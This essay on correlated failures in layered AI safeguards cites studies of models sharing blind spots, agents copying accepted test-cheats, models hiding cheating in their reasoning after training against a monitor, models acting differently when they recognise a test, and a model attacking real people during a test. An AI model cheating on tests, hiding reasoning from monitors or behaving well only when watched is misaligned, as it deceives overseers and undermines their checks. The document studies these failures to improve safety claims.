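*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both get it wrong. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. Averaged across pairs, the rate was 42% on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 13% and 33%. When 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, their differences from human ratings were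 also correlated.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. Buying from different companies only partly reduced this overlap, because the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even if they had different makers and designs. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

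Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers seem plausible to nearly everyone. A conditional miss rate also depends on how often the second model is wrong when the first one is, which the figures leave out. Suppose a model grades another's answers by comparing them with its own, and each question has three wrong options. If the grader is wrong on a random 20% of questions and picks among the wrong options at random, it will approve about 7% of the other model's wrong answers. If it is instead wrong on half of the questions the other model gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it will approve 30%.

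When Kim and colleagues used models as graders, each grader overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that takes accuracy into account. Two independent models that are each right about 90% of yes-or-no questions will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. The measure, called CAPA, counts only agreement beyond that:

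CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A CAPA score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. If the two models above agreed on 91% of questions, they would score 0.5. On questions with more than two options, CAPA treats two different wrong answers as disagreement, and it can use the probability each model gives to every option.

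Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, as measured by CAPA, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 41% to the Llama model's 51%.

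The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

More capable models can make a safer pair even when their blind spots overlap more. Suppose two weaker models each miss 30% of dangerous cases, and the second misses 40% of those the first misses. Together they miss 12%. If two stronger models each miss 10%, and the second misses 60% of those the first misses, together they miss 6%, half as many. But multiplying the individual miss rates, as if the models failed independently, is less accurate for the stronger pair. It gives 1%, a sixth of the actual rate. For the weaker pair it gives 9%, three-quarters of the actual rate.

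Neither study tested whether models overlook the same harmful actions, and exam questions may be a poor guide to that. Goel and colleagues cite an example involving two safeguards. Researchers had proposed making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge to complement training them to refuse dangerous requests. Later work found that the two methods had similar effects on a model's behaviour, so using both may add less protection than it appears to.

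### How cheating spreads among agents

Models can share a blind spot without seeing each other's work. Agents working in teams can also change one another's behaviour. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. The design and predictions of each experiment were fixed in advance.

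Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to get round the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent could only fail the test or report the problem, so any program that passed was a cheat. Two layers were meant to keep cheats out of the finished work. The first was the agent's own tendency to follow the rule, and the second was an automatic check that labelled code "accepted" if it passed. The faulty test guaranteed that the check would approve cheats, so Vaid could measure how those approvals affected the agent's tendency to follow the rule.

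Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams whose members could open a record of one another's work, 94% of agents that saw a cheat that had been accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. A developer who tested each agent alone would have missed almost all of this behaviour.

An accepted cheat gives other agents both a working method and a sign of approval. To separate the two, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed its label. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had later overturned the approval. Approval therefore mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat after its approval had been withdrawn. Approval could also lead agents to cheat when they had seen no example. When agents working alone read a sentence explaining that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30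 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 in teams that had an empty record and had not read the sentence.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check and approved only one of 172 cheats. Measured on its own, the reviewer was an excellent layer, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) cheated as well. If the reviewer always misses one cheat in 172, about 0.4 cheats will get past it when 7% of 1,000 agents cheat, and about two will when 34% cheat. More cheats get through because the layer in front of the reviewer has weakened, even though the reviewer is as accurate as before. The supervisors at Buncefield had a similar effect on the switch behind their alarms.

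Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. Some of that gap may arise because neighbours faced the same problem, and agents cheat more on some problems than on others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

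A warning from an honest agent worked better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it. A second warning reduced cheating further in another experiment with unlabelled code, where 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

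The effect seems to depend on how much of the earlier conversation an agent can still see. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent might undo most of the damage, provided it cannot open the old record.

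Not every model responds this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Most of Vaid's experiments used one OpenAI model and a planted first cheat, and every task was a programming problem. The experiments show that this kind of coupling can be very strong, but not how often it occurs in companies that use teams of agents.

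Vaid recommended that systems accept code only after it has passed hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, though the experiments did not test this. If the cheats stay there, the next agent can copy them even when the reviewer does its job almost perfectly.

### Training against a monitor

Developers can create another kind of coupling during training. Suppose a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts and flags signs of cheating, and the developer penalises the model in training each time it is flagged. The flags will probably become rarer, but the developer cannot tell from the monitor's records alone whether the model is cheating less or only showing fewer signs of cheating in its reasoning.

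Suppose the model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs before this training, and the monitor flags 90 of them. After training, the monitor flags nine. If the model now cheats in ten runs, the training has worked and the monitor's miss rate is still 10%. If it cheats in 60, the miss rate has risen to 85%. To find out which has happened, the developer needs another check that played no part in the training.

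Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which a monitor that read models' reasoning could detect cheating in programming tasks. When researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. A 2026 study found that concealment could arise even when training penalised only a model's final actions, and could carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

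The Royal Navy had made a similar mistake when it promoted captains for having shiny watertight doors. In both cases, people rewarded a sign of safety that could improve while actual safety got worse. A developer who keeps the monitor out of training loses a useful source of correction but can better tell whether the other corrections have worked.

### When the hazard responds to the test

Unlike a flood, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises a safety test, which can make the measured performance of every layer misleading. In the mock attacks on nuclear sites, the guards knew about the test, but here the model, which is in the attacker's position, may know. Such a change in behaviour is neither a shared blind spot nor behavioural coupling in the sense used so far, because it is a change in the hazard rather than in another layer.

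*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's article, tracks the properties that let monitors catch a model's misbehaviour. In pre-release tests, many of these properties were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. In 96% of the runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

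A model can consider that it may be in a test and then behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company examined activity inside the model and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

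A 2025 study estimated the effect of test awareness on models trained to avoid covert rule-breaking. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that removing awareness of the test from the models' reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and that adding it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The training had also made models more likely to mention being tested, from 0.9% to 5.5% of the time for one model and from 2.3% to 4.5% for another. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test. To that extent, the training weakened the testing, an example of behavioural coupling between two layers.

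The effect can differ sharply between two versions of a model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying it was part of a benchmark of their behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice called it very tentative. If the result holds, a developer whose test was as easy to recognise as the labelled version would have underestimated the newer model's cheating about fivefold.

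Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose shifted the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use, so they may have been responding to what they mistakenly thought the test measured.

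A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not involved in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people were simulated as part of the test. This belief may not fully explain the attacks, because the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers therefore advised evaluators to treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

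Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret because the model may know it is being tested. UK AISI found that two earlier Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they were aware of being evaluated. A model may also be aware of a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models, expects more capable models to be better at concealing this awareness.

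Developers cannot correct for the problem by adding a fixed margin to their test results, since the error can go in either direction. Testing the layers together, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did, would not remove the problem either. That trial's results could apply to ordinary screening partly because tumours do not respond to being in a trial, whereas a model that detects a test can behave differently and so change what every layer has to handle.

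A more promising approach is to compare the same kinds of decision in tests and in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two. But this comparison needs many examples from real use. Developers have them for agents that meet ordinary restrictions, but hopefully never will for attempts to cause a catastrophe.

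## Writing a layered-safety claim for an AI system

Developers still have to decide whether a system is safe enough to release, and they often cite its safety layers to explain the decision. A useful claim about those layers would state how much harm gets past all of them and how anyone could check, but most published claims do not.

### What developers claim

*CivicShield* (2026), a seven-layer design for protecting government chatbots, asserts that its layers fail independently. It cites Reason's model and gives the chance that an attack passes every layer as the product of the layers' failure probabilities. By this formula, if each layer missed 10% of attacks, one attack in ten million would succeed. Its justification is that the layers draw on different fields and are designed independently. But Knight and Leveson's students also worked independently, and their programs still tended to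 fail together.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes defence in depth as "layers of independent safeguards", but does not multiply the layers' failure probabilities. It notes that developers' safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. A developer without such a limit has less reason to multiply probabilities, but also makes no claim that a test could disprove.

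Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make a weaker claim of independence. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they recommend combining several ways of detecting misuse, such as classifiers that read a model's internal activity, separate monitoring models and human reviewers. They argue that these have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes" and cite Reason for the resulting defence in depth. The claim is untested, and they acknowledge that research on combining two such methods had not quantified the benefit.

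They do take some links between layers seriously. They warn that a model trained against a monitor may learn to hide bad behaviour. They recommend that red teams, the testers who play the attacker, work separately from the people who build the safeguards, because this reduces shared blind spots. They also recommend that safety cases account for the possibility that a monitor colludes with the model it watches.

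However, one of their suggestions could lead a developer to count too many layers. They suggest having a small model check every prompt and pass uncertain cases to a larger one. This saves money, but the larger model never checks a dangerous prompt that the small one confidently clears. The two models therefore amount to one layer against such prompts, much like the crew and the valves at Macondo.

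OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* does not say whether the company's defences fail independently. OpenAI writes that it layers them so that "all of them would need to fail" before an incident, which is true of any layered defence and doesn't indicate how often all the layers fail together. More usefully, OpenAI tests components both individually and end to end, and an end-to-end test counts joint failures whatever their cause.

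After incidents with a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and rebuilt the safety system around defence in depth and monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It turned the failures into new tests and found that improving performance on them led to safer behaviour in real use. Tests like these can include interactions that nobody predicted, but only if someone noticed them in use.

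Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives much more detail. It covers protections for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's standard calls for a series of layers, "each designed to catch misuse attempts that might pass through previous barriers". This describes a conditional miss rate, but most of the published figures are for the classifiers that block harmful exchanges in real time. For example, these classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 altered versions of 25 harmful biology questions. Anthropic argues that its safeguards create significant obstacles to misuse, but does not claim that the layers fail independently or test whether they do.

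One of Anthropic's plans comes close to measuring a conditional rate. The company pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get round a model's safeguards. It planned to run slower, more powerful monitors on these people's sessions to see how often they catch someone who has beaten the real-time classifiers. The result could overstate how well the monitors work, because participants earn money by beating the classifiers and have little reason to evade the monitors too, as a real attacker would try to do.

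In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the same monitors also estimate how often people breach the classifiers in ordinary use. If Anthropic knows what share of breaches the monitors catch, it can correct for the ones they miss. But if the monitors and classifiers share a blind spot, breaches that exploit it will be missing from both the estimate and the figure used to correct it.

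Anthropic also exempts some vetted users from the real-time classifiers. For these users, vetting replaces the classifiers instead of adding a layer, so a layered-safety claim has to specify which users it covers.

More recent documents cover more kinds of risk. Anthropic has committed to writing sabotage risk reports for frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and has published one for Opus 4.6. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes the safeguards by the exchanges they should block. These exchanges are the same as for Fable 5, except that Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Such a description specifies what a layer should do, but not how often it fails when another layer has already failed.

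### Independence before credit

Chemical plants and refineries have a stricter convention, which the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American engineering body, set out in its 2001 book *Layer of Protection Analysis*. Engineers estimate how often a hazard arises, then credit each layer with reducing the risk, usually by at least a factor of ten. To be credited, a layer must be able to stop the hazard by itself. It must also be independent of whatever caused the hazard and of every other credited layer, and it must be possible to test and audit. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in such plants, requires designers to assess common-cause failures among the layers and between the layers and the ordinary control system.

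By this convention, the three alarms on Tank 912 at Buncefield could have counted as one layer at most, because they shared a gauge. Once supervisors began waiting for the alarms, even that credit was arguably too much. A stuck gauge would then start the overflow, and a layer cannot be credited with stopping an event that its own failure causes.

Before the accident, an analyst could easily have missed that the supervisors and the alarms were no longer separate layers, because only someone who knew how the supervisors worked in practice would have seen it.

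Applied strictly to AI, the convention would give no credit to a monitor built from the model it watches, or to a reviewer who sees the monitor's verdict first. That may be too harsh, since both can still stop some harm. Measuring each layer's conditional miss rate would show how much credit to give it. If nobody can measure that rate, giving the layer no credit is safer.

Judging by the sources cited here, US state laws on advanced AI do not appear to require developers to show that their safety layers fail independently. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 by auditors independent of the developer, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois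 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit might still help if the developer has made a claim specific enough to check.

### Two formulas for dependence

Engineers who know that their layers are not independent have other ways to estimate joint failure. The beta factor, which nuclear engineers began using in the 1970s, assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures comes from a cause that disables its twin as well. If each part fails with probability *Q*, then approximately

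P(both fail) = β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]²

If two parts each fail 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared, both fail together about 0.108% of the time, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. Adding a third identical part lowers the figure only to about 0.1%, because the shared failures affect it too.

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the US nuclear regulator, has formulas for people. *N* is the second person's miss rate when the first person's failure has no influence. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, and the formula gives the conditional miss rate. With *N* = 0.01 for both people, the results are:

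| Dependence | Formula | Conditional miss rate | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.06 | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.15 | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.505 | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1% |

High dependence is modeled as though the second person repeats the first person's failure half the time and otherwise acts independently. The second person repeats the failure one time in seven under moderate dependence and one time in 20 under low dependence. Even low dependence makes a joint miss six times as likely as it would be if the two people were fully independent.

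Analysts usually choose the level of dependence by judgement, based on factors such as whether the same people do both tasks and how close together in time. Data can sometimes replace that judgement. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the testers missed 86% of the commands overall and 95% of those that the classifier had allowed. The second figure would be 93% under high dependence, so the true level seems to lie between high and complete, though the sample was small.

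Neither of the handbook's formulas predicts adaptation. When two people are equally good, the formulas keep the second person's overall miss rate at 1% and increase the share of those misses that fall on cases the first person also missed. But someone who relaxes because a colleague is checking misses more cases in total, so *N* changes.

In these formulas, the conditional miss rate is also never below *N*, so they cannot describe someone who tries harder because help has arrived, as Bunn thought guards might. They also don't capture what happens when the first layer improves. At a fixed level of dependence, halving the first layer's misses halves the joint misses, but the experiments on rare targets suggest the real gain would be smaller.

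### Mapping who controls what

Analysts need to know how the layers affect one another to find out what might make *N* change. Leveson's method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with arrows for instructions going out and information coming back. For each instruction, they ask whether harm could follow if a controller failed to give it, gave it wrongly, gave it at the wrong time or stopped it too soon. Then they look for causes, including a controller's mistaken beliefs about the rest of the system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists STPA among the methods that researchers have applied to AI.

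A drawing of this kind for Überlingen would have shown two arrows for instructions to each crew, one from the controller and one from TCAS, but no arrow for sending the TCAS advice automatically to the controller.

An imaginary insurance company has an AI agent that answers customers' emails and can change the bank account that receives a payout. The company has three layers of protection against fraudsters who try to redirect other people's money. The model's developer has trained it to refuse suspicious changes, a monitor scores each change the agent attempts and blocks the worst, and a clerk approves or rejects whatever the monitor allows.

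A Swiss cheese drawing would have three slices. A control drawing would add several links between them:

- Clerks believe that the monitor has already removed most fraud, and nothing tells them when it is off.
- Victims complain weeks later to another department, so clerks seldom learn which approvals were mistakes.
- Engineers retrain the monitor on clerks' decisions, so a careless approval can make it more likely to allow similar fraud in future.
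- The agent writes the summary that the clerk reads, so a fraudster who fools the agent may also mislead the clerk.

Analysts using STPA don't assign probabilities to these links, and they find only the links they think of or hear about from staff. In practice, the method is useful for choosing what to test, especially in a system with as many barriers as Hoffman and Wilkinson's drilling rig.

### One claim, rewritten

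The insurer's first draft reads, "Training stops 90% of fraudulent requests, the monitor stops 95% and clerks stop 80%. The layers are independent, so only one fraudulent request in 1,000 succeeds." Each percentage comes from a separate test.

To check the total, testers send 10,000 fake fraudulent requests through the working service, mixed with ordinary ones and aimed at dummy accounts. The agent attempts 1,000 of the requested changes, as the company expected. The monitor allows 150 of those, or 15% instead of 5%. Clerks approve 90 of the 150, or 60% instead of 20%. As a result, 0.9% of the fraudulent requests succeed, nine times the claimed rate.

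The testers then repeat the experiment with one layer missing:

| Arrangement | Successes per 10,000 fraudulent requests |
|---|---|
| All three layers | 90 |
| No clerks | 150 |
| No monitor, and clerks know | 200 |
| No monitor, but clerks think it is on | 350 |
| A model without safety training | 200 |

Every layer is worth keeping, since removing any of them lets more fraud through. However, the clerks only reduce successful frauds from 150 to 90, although the company expected them to stop four-fifths. Switching the monitor off without telling the clerks is worse than never having had it. But it would have to be off without their knowledge about 42% of the time to cancel its benefit, so it makes sense to keep the monitor and tell the clerks about outages.

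The insurer also needs to know why the clerks miss 60% of what the monitor allows. In the test where clerks know the monitor is off, engineers can leave it running silently and record which changes it would have allowed. Suppose clerks miss 40% of those changes, but only 20% of all the changes the agent attempts. The fraud that gets past the monitor would then be harder for clerks to catch too, which would explain half of the rise from 20% to 60%. The other half would come from how clerks behave when they believe the monitor is on. Showing clerks more evidence on their screens might help with the hard cases, but it would not necessarily make them look more carefully.

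The company can now write a better claim:

> From January to March, 0.9% of 10,000 simulated fraudulent requests succeeded (plausible range 0.7% to 1.1%). The monitor missed 15% of the fraud that the agent attempted, and clerks missed 60% of what the monitor allowed. When the monitor was off and the clerks didn't know, 3.5% of requests succeeded. We will repeat the full test every six months and before any major change to the model, the monitor or the clerks' work. Clerks have enough time to check each change as if there were no monitor. These figures cover only the kinds of fraud we tested.

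This makes the service look worse than the first draft, but a manager can now see that the clerks are the layer to work on, and an auditor can repeat the test.

### What the tests cost

To estimate a layer's conditional miss rate, testers need cases that have already got past the other layers. Only 150 of the insurer's 10,000 fakes reached the clerks, enough to estimate the clerks' miss rate to within about eight percentage points. If the first two layers let through a tenth as many, testers would need 100,000 fakes for the same precision. They can save money by reusing old cases that got through, but the layers may since have changed in ways that make those cases too easy to catch.

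Whole-stack tests capture every interaction among the layers, including ones nobody has thought of, but their results apply only to the staff, software and attacks tested. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises that parts of the test are fake.

Removal tests can be dangerous because they may expose real customers to fraud. The silent monitor avoids this if it can still block real fraud after the clerk has decided. Removing the safety training is harder because the insurer probably cannot obtain a version of the model without it, but testers can send fraudulent changes straight to the monitor instead. A short removal test also reveals little about lost skills. Clerks may be very alert for a week without the monitor and still have forgotten how to spot unusual fraud.

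Repeat measurements have to keep up with software that changes quickly. Anthropic can build a new classifier from examples of recent jailbreaks in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours. In one experiment, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. A full test with clerks might take weeks, which is too long to delay an urgent repair. A company could run a small fixed set of cases after every change and save the full test for major changes and regular intervals. Anthropic has committed to reassessing its safeguards at least once a year and to considering the same factors before it deploys a new kind of model.

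A change in one layer may undermine another that nobody has touched. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends using updates to recheck the assumptions on which earlier safeguards depend. The insurer should also recheck them after changes that engineers would never record as updates, such as a bonus for clerks who approve requests faster.

Requiring each layer to meet its own standard without relying on the others stops managers from using one layer as a reason to weaken another, as the offshore engineers did with their cheaper pipes. Shah and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Their second line of defence should prevent harm even if training has failed, and they would test it by letting a red team prompt or retrain the model to attempt harm.

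Such a standard can prevent useful reductions in work. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists had less work because one reader instead of two examined most of the scans. A strict rule against relying on the software to justify removing a reader would have forbidden this. A reasonable exception would let an organisation make such a reduction after testing the whole system with the reduction in place, as the Swedish researchers did, provided it keeps testing.

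### Harms too rare to count

Unlike the insurer, which can count frauds, a developer worried about a biological weapon cannot estimate the risk by counting catastrophes. Anthropic wrote that nobody could yet make confident numerical statements about the risk of catastrophic harm from this kind of misuse. Simulated attacks give only limited assurance. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than one attack in a million succeeds would take about three million tests without a failure.

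Testing in stages requires far fewer tests. Suppose each of three layers misses 1% of the cases that reach it, so one case in a million gets past all three. Observing 100 complete failures would take about 100 million tests. Observing 100 failures at each stage takes only 10,000 tests per stage, or 30,000 in all. The three miss rates can be multiplied because the second and third are measured only on cases that the earlier layers missed.

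Only 100 cases get past the first layer, but the second stage needs 10,000, so testers would have to create variations on those 100. Anthropic does something similar when it trains classifiers, using a language model to generate variations on reported jailbreaks. If most of the 100 cases rely on the same trick, most of the variations will too, and the test will mainly measure how well the second layer defends against that trick. Using the same variations for training and testing would make the layer look better than it is.

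A success rate can also be the wrong measure when the attacker is a person who learns. Someone who finds a working jailbreak can reuse it until the developer blocks it. In an early challenge with Anthropic's classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got answers to all eight, after at least 33 hours' work each and 50 on average. For attackers who learn, hours of skilled work are a better measure than the share of prompts blocked. Anthropic cautioned, however, that its deployed classifiers were smaller than those in the challenge and might be less robust.

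Adding another layer may increase the hours needed to break the system by less than you would expect from the layer's miss rate. Suppose an attacker needs one trick to beat each of two layers and has 100 candidates for each. If the system gives the same refusal whichever layer blocks a prompt, the attacker may have to try up to 10,000 combinations. If the refusals reveal which layer responded, the attacker can beat one layer and then the other in at most 200 attempts. In a test of the whole stack, the red team should therefore see everything a real attacker would see.

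Anthropic also stated its expectations in days, forecasting that publicly known, highly effective jailbreaks that work across a whole subject would be available on no more than about one day in five to ten. It can later check its records to see whether this was too optimistic, although the records won't include jailbreaks that people keep secret.

Developers who cannot measure how later layers perform after earlier ones fail can still set a cautious upper limit on how often attacks succeed. The layers cannot all fail together more often than the best one fails, provided its miss rate comes from the working system and covers the same attacks. The insurer's monitor misses 5% of all the fraud in the tests, so without the later measurements the company could have claimed that at most 5% succeeds. This limit is more than five times the true figure, but it does not depend on the clerks or the training.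 A developer that needs a lower figure must gather evidence about the other layers or restrict what the system can do.
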